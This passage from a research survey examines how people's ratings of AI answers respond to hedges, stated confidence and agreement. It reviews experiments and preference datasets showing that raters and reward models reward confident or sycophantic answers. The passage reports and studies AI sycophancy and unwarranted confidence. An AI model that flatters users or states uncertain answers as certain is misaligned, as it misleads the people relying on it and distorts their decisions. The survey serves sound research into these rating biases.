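A language model scored the finished work against a rubric. People scored the work from some of the sessions in the same way, and their scores correlated with the model's at 0.68 for the first group of tasks and 0.74 for the charts. Imai and colleagues estimated the effort a session took by counting the tokens (words or parts of words) the user wrote and adding half the number the AI wrote, since reading takes less effort than writing.

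| What people rated | Sessions | Correlation with quality | Correlation with cost, adjusted for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the outcome | 155 | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| Communication | 41 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Satisfaction | 184 | 0.03 | −0.24 |
| Speed (charts) | 42 | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| Effectiveness (charts) | 42 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Confidence (charts) | 42 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Even when people rated the quality of the outcome, their ratings hardly correlated with the rubric score. Errors in the scoring can explain only part of this. If ratings correlated at 0.5 with human scores, and the language model's scores were the human scores plus noise, the ratings should still correlate with the model's scores at about 0.34. The 42 chart sessions are too few to rule out a correlation of 0.3 in either direction.

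User ratings and the rubric may also measure different things. Someone planning a holiday knows whether the hotels suit her, while an outside judge can only guess. Her rating could therefore accurately reflect how well the plan met her needs, even if it differs from the plan's rubric score. This explanation is less convincing for the analysis of a table, because whether a calculation is correct doesn't depend on what the user wanted.

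Most of the ratings also did not reflect how many tokens a session took. Two trip plans received the same top quality score, although one took 854 tokens by Imai and colleagues' measure and the other took 60,324, about 71 times as many. If people minded the extra work, ratings should fall as token counts rise among sessions of similar quality, but only satisfaction ratings clearly fell.

People who put more effort into the chart were more confident in it. Imai and colleagues suggest that people may treat effort as an investment. Another possibility is that people who exchanged more messages had checked more of the work and had good reason to be confident. If so, we would expect more confidence in better charts, but there was no sign of this, though the sample is small. Of the six ratings, confidence comes closest to trust in the output, but a developer who uses it to measure trust may partly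 be measuring how long people worked on the task.

Asking people directly about time may not solve the problem. Imai and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Becker, Rush and colleagues in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

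## Comparing ratings with the confidence an output expresses

A rater who can't check an answer may go by how sure it sounds. The tenant could receive the same advice about her deposit in three versions:

- Plain: "Your landlord may not keep the deposit to pay for repainting."
- Hedged: "I'm not sure, but it seems your landlord may not keep the deposit to pay for repainting."
- Certain: "I'm certain your landlord may not keep the deposit to pay for repainting."

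A researcher can measure how much the wording matters by showing each version to a different random group and recording the rating, a trust score and each person's final answer. Some of the advice should be wrong, so that the researcher can tell whether a hedge makes people more careful about mistakes or only makes them ignore the system. A fourth version with a neutral opening as long as the hedge, such as "On the question of your deposit," would show whether raters mind the uncertainty or just the extra words.

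A rater can be right to give the hedged version a lower rating. Suppose the tenant gains 1 point by acting on a right answer, loses c points by acting on a wrong one, and gets 0 points if she looks it up herself. If the answer is right with probability p, acting on it is worth p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above c / (1 + c). That threshold is 50% if she loses as much from a wrong answer as she gains from a right one, and 80% if she loses four times as much. She can infer from a well-placed hedge that p is below the threshold. But a rater who knows neither p nor c can't tell whether the hedge was warranted, only that it leaves more work to do.

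### Medical questions with and without hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, ran most of this test with 404 people in the United States. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions whose answers few lay people would know, and they could search the web. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional search engine, adapted from real Microsoft Copilot answers. Half of these answers were wrong. In two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). Kim and colleagues chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

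| | No hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matches the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer is right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | |
| Desire to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |

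First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI by 6 percentage points and raised accuracy by 9. General hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but neither change was statistically significant.

Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so people who rejected right and wrong answers equally often would have lost as much accuracy as they gained. Since accuracy rose, they must have rejected wrong answers more often than right ones. The hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong, so people probably found the errors by checking. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

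Random hedges would help people less if the AI were more accurate. When the AI was right, a first-person hedge lowered participants' accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. When it was wrong, the hedge raised their accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%. On these figures, random first-person hedges stop improving overall accuracy once the AI is right about 74% of the time. General hedges lowered accuracy more when the AI was right (94.8% to 83.1%) and raised it more when the AI was wrong (32.8% to 48.0%), which puts their limit at about 57%. The analysis was exploratory and the estimates are rough, but if an AI is right 90% of the time, hedging at random would probably make people less accurate.

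Hedges lowered people's confidence in the answers but did not detectably change their beliefs about the system. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites this experiment, along with another, as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can increase trust and satisfaction. The experiment doesn't support that claim, because the hedges were deliberately unreliable, no measure of trust rose significantly, and the desire to use the system fell in the first-person group.

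Kim and colleagues didn't ask anyone to score the answers for quality or choose between them. Their results link hedges to trust and reliance but provide no evidence about preference ratings.

Signals of uncertainty don't always make people more cautious, either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more often but no better at spotting its errors. A single signal for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. Marking uncertainty on relations within the answer led people to do less checking of their own. They may have treated the markings as a check that somebody had already done.

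### Plain statements that people take as certain

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested a wider range of phrases in a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries. Twenty-five people saw 106 questions, each with only the first words of an AI agent's reply, such as "I think it's". They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer later. They looked up about 90% of the replies that began with a hedge. They relied on nearly 90% of those that began with words of certainty and nearly 90% of the plain replies, which had neither, so an assistant can sound certain without saying that it is.

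In later versions of the game, people saw whole answers and learned after each round whether they had been right. In one version, the agent's confidence matched its accuracy, and players made the right choice 97% of the time. In another, the agent gave five wrong answers worded as certain during the first 20 rounds. Players relied on such answers 73% of the time. Over the remaining 30 rounds, when the agent's wording was accurate again, they made the right choice only 86% of the time. A third group instead saw five right answers with needless hedges, and their rate of right choices recovered fully, to 98%.

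Each version had only 25 players, and Zhou and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring fifth to remove people who were clicking carelessly, so the exact figures may be imprecise. If the pattern holds, overconfidence does more lasting damage than excessive hedging. A rating given right after the first confident answer would miss that damage, because the rater doesn't yet know the answer was wrong.

### Assertive answers and unnoticed errors

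*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined ratings directly. The researchers had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that made some outputs assertive and others cautious. One group of crowdworkers scored 1,500 outputs for quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive each output was. The researchers then marked errors in a sample of 300 outputs themselves.

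Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive outputs. They also marked more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, although Hosking and colleagues found fewer in the cautious outputs. Quality scores also rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68.

But the instructions changed more than tone. Cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims, which is probably why they contained fewer errors. Models told to be cautious refused the task 24% of the time, compared with 3.5% normally, though Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main comparison of errors. They also acknowledge that their own marks are an imperfect standard.

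The correlation of 0.68 may partly run the other way, with quality affecting perceived assertiveness. Hosking and colleagues also included outputs that models had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers marked these as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the prompt. They seem to have found other faults in outputs they had already decided were bad, and may likewise have found an output more assertive once they had decided it was good.

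### A penalty for hedges without a bonus for certainty

Zhou and colleagues looked for the same bias in four datasets that developers used to train a reward model, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They counted how often hedges and words of certainty appeared in the answers raters chose and in those they rejected.

| | Share of chosen answers | Share of rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
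| Contain words of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Hedges and words of certainty were both slightly more common in rejected answers. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than answers with words of certainty. They also chose plain answers 9% more often than answers with words of certainty.

Raters who only penalise hedges teach a model to drop its warnings and state everything plainly. If they rewarded claims of certainty, the model would learn to add phrases like "I'm certain", which a developer could count and discourage. Missing warnings are harder to notice, yet the trivia players relied on plain statements as often as on emphatic ones. Removing "I'm certain" would do little to fix this, so the developer would have to put hedges back where the model is likely to be wrong.

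Higher ratings for outputs that use words of certainty would suggest that raters treat a confident tone as a sign of competence. Lower ratings for hedged outputs could have the same explanation, but raters may also dislike the extra words or want an answer they can use immediately.

The penalty for hedging may be partly deserved. When Zhou and colleagues had nine language models answer exam questions, answers with hedges were right 32% of the time, and answers with words of certainty were right 53% of the time. If the hedged answers in the preference data were also worse, raters could have rejected them for their errors. The datasets don't compare hedged and certain versions of the same answer, so the counts can't rule this out. One of the four datasets is synthetic, and some of its choices may not come from people.

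Even taken at face value, the penalty for hedging is small. The table implies that an answer containing a hedge was chosen about 47% of the time.

### Whether hedges signal incompetence or extra work

Raters might mark down a hedged answer because they take confidence as a sign of competence, in which case the lower rating reflects trust. Citations can similarly raise trust even when the support is weak, according to research cited in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*. Raters might instead mark down the answer because they would have to check it before acting on it, in which case the rating reflects readiness to rely on it.

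| Experiment | If confidence signals competence | If a hedged answer is less usable |
|---|---|---|
| People rate the system's next answer, which has no hedge | Rating falls | No change |
| The hedge blames the question ("The law is unclear") and not the system ("I don't know this area well") | Hedge costs less | Hedge costs about the same |
| The interface makes the answer quick to check | Hedge costs about the same | Hedge costs less |

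Kim and colleagues' data bear on the first experiment. People who saw first-person hedges rated their confidence in the unhedged answers at 3.88, close to the 3.95 in the group that saw no hedges. They also agreed with the unhedged answers about as often (79.5% compared with 80.9%). The hedges mostly cast doubt on the answers that contained them, which favours the second explanation. These figures come from separate statistical models, so a small effect on the unhedged answers could have gone undetected.

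How competent a system seems probably also matters when people decide whether to use it again, even if usability explains more of what they do with a single answer. Only first-person hedges reduced people's desire to use the system. If people objected only to the extra work, general hedges should have reduced that desire too, since they lowered agreement with the hedged answers by 14 percentage points. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the people who saw first-person hedges blamed the system's limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw general hedges.

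The competence explanation could still hold even though the trust score didn't change, because the scale averages beliefs about the system's ability, goodwill and integrity. Someone who hears "I'm not sure" may think the system less able but more honest, and the two would cancel out. A fall of about 0.2 points would also be within the margin of error. To test the explanation, researchers would need to score ability separately.

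*REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang et al., 2024) offers stronger evidence that people can infer competence from tone. Fifty people played a trivia game with two agents. Both agents used moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's", but one also used words of certainty and the other also used hedges. Players never saw the agents' answers, so they had little besides the wording to judge the agents by. They rated the confident agent's competence at 3.35 out of 5 and the hedging agent's at 2.45. 74% said they would work with the confident agent again, compared with 39.8% for the hedging agent.

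Yet players relied on the moderate phrases more often when they came from the hedging agent (57% of the time) than when they came from the confident agent (52%). "I'm pretty sure" may sound like a strong claim from an agent that usually hedges and a weak one from an agent that is usually certain. Players still relied on the confident agent far more overall (about 67% of the time, compared with 41%) because its other phrases expressed certainty. A researcher with only the competence ratings would have predicted the overall difference correctly but been wrong about the difference for identical phrases.

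In another experiment with 50 people, players relied on hedged answers more often for mathematics (14.6% of the time) than for law (7.3%), perhaps because they expect computers to be good at calculation. Greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" made an agent seem much warmer but raised reliance by less than 2%, which fits the weak effect of warmth in Yazan and colleagues' experiment.

None of these experiments asked people to choose between two answers, as annotators do. Annotators rarely have to act on an answer, but they may mark down a hedged one on behalf of the person who asked. The third experiment in the table could test this if half of the raters also had to make a decision. If hedging lowered ratings more among the raters who had to decide, and less when the answer was quick to check, that would be good evidence that ratings reflect readiness to rely on an answer.

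### How reward models score hedges

The reward model that developers trained on the four datasets penalised hedges far more heavily than the raters had. Zhou and colleagues gave it a question about a capital city, followed by an opening phrase with no answer after it. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those with words of certainty 0.82 and those with hedges −1.86. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, the 5.89 gap between plain openings and hedges means a plain opening would beat a hedge more than 99% of the time. Part of the gap may come from the artificial test, since raters would not have seen anything like an opening phrase on its own.

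Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, appended a line such as "Confidence: 9" to complete answers from RewardBench, a test set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this line, reward models consistently scored the copy with high confidence (7 to 10) above the one with low confidence (0 to 3), whether the answer was good or bad. When the better answer in a pair had the low number and the worse answer had the high one, the models picked the worse answer much more often than without the added lines.

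Preference datasets rarely contain confidence scores, so this bias can't come directly from raters' opinions of them. The reward models may have generalised from the tone of the answers, or from a link between high numbers and good things in their pretraining text. A bias in a reward model is therefore weak evidence of the same bias in its raters.

The problem persists in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the model that Zhou and colleagues had used and four later ones, including the leader on the updated RewardBench 2. They compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" on four sets of questions. The table gives the results for the leading model, Skywork-Llama-8B, before and after a correction described below.

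| Questions | Right but hedged answer beats a wrong plain one | Wrong hedged answer beats the same wrong answer without the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 26.5% → 68.1% | 0.7% → 60.2% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 46.3% → 73.0% | 2.4% → 47.1% |
| PlausibleQA (questions with plausible wrong answers) | 66.8% → 81.1% | 8.3% → 76.0% |
| BigBench (mixed reasoning tasks) | 43.0% → 66.5% | 10.0% → 55.7% |

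In mathematics, the model scored a hedged right answer below an unhedged wrong one nearly three times out of four. Across the four sets, it picked the right answer about 73% of the time when neither answer had a hedge, and about 46%, slightly below chance, when only the right one did. The result in the last column is arguably worse. A wrong answer is less harmful with a hedge, but the model almost always scored the hedged version lower.

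Accuracy fell by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points for the four newer models and by only 9 for the old one. But the old model picked the right answer only about half the time even without hedges, so it had less accuracy to lose. The hedge also makes an answer longer, and Fein and colleagues found that the newer models tend to give longer answers lower scores. Skywork-Llama-8B picked the right answer to mathematics questions 75.2% of the time when that answer was concise and 67.7% when it was wordy. Replacing the hedge with a neutral opening of the same length would show how much of the fall is due to length.

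### Three ways to correct the bias

Leng and colleagues propose two corrections, both for assistants that state a confidence score after each answer. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. It starts from pairs in which raters chose one answer and rejected the other, and makes two copies of each answer, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. The training then pushes the reward model to score the chosen answer higher with high confidence than with low, and the rejected answer higher with low confidence than with high. The penalty it minimises for each pair is

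−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high)),

where R is the reward model's score and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), as in the Bradley–Terry model. Nothing in this expression compares the chosen answer with the rejected one, so the developer has to start with a reward model that can already tell them apart. The assistant then trains against the corrected model in the usual way.

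The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores while the assistant is training:

1. The assistant answers a question and states a confidence s, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
2. The software removes the confidence statement, and the reward model scores the bare answer, giving r.
3. The software keeps a running average of these scores, m, in which each new batch counts for 10%.
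4. The assistant receives the reward r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5).

Stating high confidence increases what an answer earns only when the answer scores above the running average. Suppose that average is 1. An answer that scores 3 earns 4.6 if the assistant stated a confidence of 0.9, and 1.4 if it stated 0.1. An answer that scores 0 earns −0.8 at a confidence of 0.9, and 0.8 at 0.1.

On a set of school mathematics problems, PPO-M reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary training, and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. PPO-C also reduced the gap. But neither correction checks whether an answer is true. PPO-M treats the answers raters chose as deserving confidence, and PPO-C does the same for answers with a high reward. If raters favoured long answers, the assistant would learn to express confidence in them.

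Fein and colleagues' correction works inside the reward model and needs no retraining. Before it produces a score, a reward model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues collected these lists for hedged and unhedged copies of the same answers, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that separates hedged answers from plain ones. For every new answer, they subtract the part of h that lies along p,

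h − (p·h)p,

and let the model compute its score from what remains.

The last step of a reward model is usually a weighted sum of these numbers. When it is, the hedged and plain copies used to find p receive the same average score after the correction, because their averages differed only along p. The two copies of an individual answer can still score differently, and these differences are useful. When Skywork-Llama-8B could identify the right answer, the corrected model preferred the plain version of it 59% to 74% of the time, depending on the questions. When it couldn't, it preferred the plain version only 23% to 51% of the time. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed, from 89.4% to 89.3%.

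Before the correction, the model scored the plain version higher at least 93% of the time when it could identify the right answer. After the correction, it scored a needlessly hedged version higher in between a quarter and two-fifths of those cases. An assistant trained against the corrected model might start to hedge answers that it should state plainly.

Hedging can even earn a model reward. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, penalises hedges because a model could otherwise fill its captions with "possibly" and "appears to be" to avoid being marked wrong. It allows longer captions more hedges and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each one over the limit, so five extra hedges reduce the reward by 39%. The penalty targets systematic hedging, but it doesn't depend on whether a particular hedge was warranted.

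Removing too much of a reward model's preference for confidence can also destroy useful information. In a related test, Fein and colleagues appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to right and wrong answers and measured the correlation between the label the reward model scored highest and the answer's correctness. The full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. A half-strength correction left Skywork-Llama-8B at 0.35. Developers should measure how well a reward model already matches confidence to accuracy before deciding how much of its preference for confidence to remove.

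## Comparing ratings with agreement and flattery

A researcher can add "I'm not sure, but" to an answer without changing its advice. Agreement is harder to isolate, because changing whether an answer agrees with the user usually changes its accuracy too. Suppose the tenant writes, "My landlord can't keep my deposit to pay for repainting, can he?" and gives a high rating to an answer that agrees with her. Her rating may be a sound judgement of quality if she is right, but if she is wrong, she was probably rewarding something other than quality.

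In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as sycophancy only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. By this standard, an assistant that confirms a correct date or respects a genuine preference is not being sycophantic.

### Labelling the user's claims

A researcher can test ratings for a bias towards agreement in four steps:

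1. Label each claim that the user makes as valid, invalid or something in between, such as contested.
2. Score how far each answer agrees with the claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' scale runs from 0 for a strong challenge, through 3 for a neutral answer, to 6 for explicit validation.
3. For each pair of answers, note whether the rater preferred the more agreeable one, preferred the less agreeable one, or chose between two answers with the same score.
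4. Among claims with the same label, take the share of pairs in which the more agreeable answer won and subtract the share in which the less agreeable answer won. The result is the margin.

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| User's claim | More agreeable answer wins | Same score | Less agreeable answer wins | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 40% | 36% | 24% | +16 |
| Invalid | 30% | 44% | 26% | +4 |

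If raters cared only about accuracy, the margin would be positive on valid claims and negative on invalid ones, whereas if they only liked to hear agreement, it would be positive and equal on both. If the two influences simply add together and the claims are otherwise alike, agreement contributes 10 points here (the average of 16 and 4) and accuracy contributes 6 (half the difference).

If every claim in the data is valid, nobody can tell whether raters reward agreement in general or only agreement with valid claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that raters may have a good reason to reward agreement in such data, but the data may still teach a model that agreement in general earns a high score.

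### Agreement in three preference datasets

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta applied this test to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries choose the best of four answers. A language model found and labelled the claims and scored the answers. The last column of the table excludes ties.

| Dataset | More agreeable answer wins | Same score | Less agreeable answer wins | Margin | More agreeable answer's share without ties |
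|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call these margins weak. They argue that the results undermine a common explanation of sycophancy, namely that models flatter users because annotators generally prefer agreement.

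The margins look small partly because of the ties. A reward model can learn about agreement only from pairs that differ in it, and in those pairs the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. One unit of extra length had about the same effect in Search Arena. Random errors in the scoring would also pull the margins towards zero. The language model matched human judgements on about 92% of items in two checks, but at least one check tested only yes-or-no judgements of whether agreement was inappropriate, so the accuracy of the seven-step scores is less certain.

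An earlier analysis of HH-RLHF seems to contradict the Meta team's conclusion. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They predicted raters' choices from a weighted sum of these features, much as LMSYS later did with length. Their predictions were right for 71.3% of the pairs held back for testing, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

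Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the best. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability that raters would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%. The statistical method pulls every estimate towards zero, so the true effects may be somewhat larger.

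The maximum of 56% in one analysis is close to the 59% in the other, so the dispute is mostly about interpretation. The figures also measure slightly different things, because Sharma and colleagues compared answers that were alike on the other features, while the Meta team did not adjust for length or quality. But Sharma and colleagues did not label users' beliefs as valid or invalid, so some of the matching they counted was warranted. Adjusting for truthfulness solves this only to the extent that GPT-4 could tell which answer was true.

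### Invalid claims and how the ratings were collected

The averages hide large differences between kinds of claim. These are some of the margins that Bhattacharjee and colleagues report:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
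| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

On factual topics, raters in all three datasets favoured agreement less when the claim was contested, as one would expect if they gave some weight to accuracy. On moral topics, HH-RLHF raters largely stopped favouring agreement when the claim was invalid, but Chatbot Arena voters still favoured it. If ties were as common among these votes as in Chatbot Arena overall, the more agreeable answer won about 74% of the votes that were not ties.

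The figure of +23.4 needs some caution. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report only that each of these groups contained more than 100 comparisons, and the margin of error for a group of about 100 would be about 13 points. A language model also decided which moral claims were invalid. A voter who believes a lie was justified and prefers the answer that defends it may agree with the answer's moral judgement, not just enjoy the support.

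Still, the difference between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment is too large to be due to chance alone, and it may come from how each project collected its ratings. Chatbot Arena visitors judge answers to their own messages, so a visitor who describes a quarrel is often involved in it. HH-RLHF crowdworkers had to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment annotators, who took part in a project about differences in values, may have weighed values more explicitly than Chatbot Arena visitors do when they pick a favourite answer.

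As the user's claim became more consequential, the margin also rose from 7.8 to 16.3 in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. People may want support most on serious matters of their own and be more careful with other people's. But the datasets also contain different questions and answers, and Community Alignment's many ties suggest that its answers differed less in how much they agreed with the user. A researcher could separate these explanations by having the same pairs rated by people who hold the claim, people who pretend to hold it and people told to judge on behalf of others.

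Sharma and colleagues made part of that comparison using 266 prompts they wrote, in each of which a user states a misconception. They showed crowdworkers two replies, one that corrected the user with an explanation and one that argued persuasively for the mistake. The crowdworkers had not written the prompts and could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The sycophantic reply agreed with somebody else, so crowdworkers' preference for it in some cases is better evidence that they failed to spot a plausible falsehood than that they liked to hear agreement.

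The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, made a similar mistake, scoring the sycophantic reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Developers who want raters to reward corrections should therefore include reasons with the corrections in their data.

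### Approval and disapproval in personal conflicts

People may be less willing to accept a correction when they have a position to defend. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people in the United States to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to the preprint (Cheng and colleagues, 2025), they instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable.

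The table shows how participants' answers differed between the approving chatbot and the disapproving one.

| What participants rated | Difference in points | Difference in percent |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the responses (1–7) | +0.46 | +9% |
| Trust in the model's capability (0–7) | +0.43 | +8% |
| Trust in the model's integrity (0–7) | +0.45 | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions (1–7) | +0.61 | +13% |
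| Belief that they had been in the right (1–7) | +1.03 | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (1–7) | −0.49 | −10% |

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Participants rated an approving reply 9% higher for quality in one experiment and about 15% higher in the other. If the forum was right, they gave higher ratings to unwarranted agreement. In the live experiment, nobody established who was right, so some of the approval may have been deserved.

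The experiments compare approval with disapproval and have no neutral version. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. The 9% difference could therefore mean that approval raised ratings, that disapproval lowered them, or both.

Participants did not seem to realise that the approving chatbot was taking their side. They called it objective, fair or honest about as often as the disapproving one. This suggests that their ratings reflected trust rather than pleasure alone, because people who mistake support for an independent assessment have a reason to expect good advice next time. Calling the reply human-written raised its ratings but did not increase its effect on how right people felt. This fits the experiments on AI disclosure, in which labels were only weakly linked to persuasion.

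Cheng and colleagues also examined letters that participants wrote to the other person. Half of those who had received approval from the chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had received disapproval. Writing a letter is closer to acting than giving a rating is, though nobody had to send it. Without a group that wrote letters before consulting any AI, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the approving chatbot discouraging apologies and how much from the disapproving one encouraging them. If most of it came from the disapproving chatbot, people relied more on the chatbot they rated lower.

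### Adding flattery to an agreeable default

It is more useful to know how ratings change when an ordinary assistant becomes more or less agreeable than to compare one that always approves with one that always condemns, a choice developers rarely face. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested one language model, GPT-5.4-mini, with three sets of instructions and with none. The "objective" version had to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. The mildly sycophantic version could still correct the user gently, and the strongly sycophantic version had to agree even at the expense of accuracy.

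They first tested all four versions on standard sets of questions. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one version and rated it on five-point scales. One of the questions was whether a four-day working week should become the standard. The differences in the last two rows of the table are adjusted for participants' characteristics.

| | Objective | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
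|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers after a simulated user repeatedly objected | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Replies that validated the user in social situations | 50% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Satisfaction, compared with objective | – | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |
| Respectfulness, compared with objective | – | +0.78 | +0.71 | +0.81 |

Participants also trusted the objective version 0.52 points less than the default. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default on trust, satisfaction or respectfulness. The default was already agreeable, and its average satisfaction score of 4.41 out of 5 left little room for improvement. With about 50 people per version, the study could also have missed a quarter-point difference.

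In the experiments on personal conflicts, Cheng and colleagues checked that their approving chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so it probably resembled Naveed and Fain's default version more than their strongly sycophantic one. In both sets of results, an assistant loses approval when it is less agreeable than people are used to, but there is little sign that it gains approval by being more agreeable.

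Naveed and Fain do not show that people dislike accuracy. They measured accuracy in separate tests, and the policy questions had no right answers, so participants had little chance to notice which version was more accurate. The instructions also changed tone and agreement together, so participants may have disliked hearing disagreement, or only the way the objective version expressed it.

Despite the difference in ratings, people changed their opinions about equally often with every version. They became less sure of their opinions in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the default, but the overall comparison of the four versions narrowly missed statistical significance. In a separate experiment, 198 people revised their own emails after feedback from one version. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the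 mildly sycophantic version, but the finished emails did not differ detectably in quality.

### Feeling understood

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral assistant alongside a sycophantic one and gave all their assistants the same instructions on tone. The sycophantic assistant agreed with users and supported their reasoning, while the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment, 391 people each discussed a personal situation with one of the two and then rated the kinds of support it had given.

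| Kind of support | Advantage of the sycophantic assistant (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Recognition of their strengths | 0.73 |
| Understanding and care | 0.54 |
| Confidence about what to do next | 0.39 |
| Practical advice and new perspectives | 0.07 (not significant) |

This pattern is hard to explain if people were judging quality by how useful the information was. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, participants found conversations with the sycophantic assistant more helpful than those with the neutral one. If they did not get better information, as the smaller experiment suggests, they probably used "helpful" partly to mean that the assistant had understood them.

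In another experiment, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, without labels and in random order, and chose which one to continue with. Most people (54.6%) chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the 33.3% an even split would give. Those who chose it were more likely than others to say it had understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

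The choice is therefore good evidence that people liked an assistant, but weak evidence that they trusted it. Nearly half chose an assistant that did not simply agree with them, so a developer who trained on the majority's choices would ignore what those people wanted.

Over the three weeks, participants who used the sycophantic assistant also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than those who used the neutral or challenging one, but they were no more certain of their views than those who used the neutral one. These are only stated intentions, and they require little of a person when the advice endorses a plan they already had.

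Ibrahim and colleagues did not label participants' views as valid or invalid, and some participants may have had good reason to act as they planned. Because the sycophantic assistant affirmed good plans along with bad ones, the study measured the appeal of agreement in general.

### Flattery that people notice

In other experiments, reported in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026), about 1,000 people read descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life, each with an AI reply. The replies were critical, neutral, mildly supportive, openly sycophantic or effusive. Ratings of trust and competence rose from the critical replies to the neutral or mildly supportive ones, then fell as the praise became stronger, most clearly in work conflicts.

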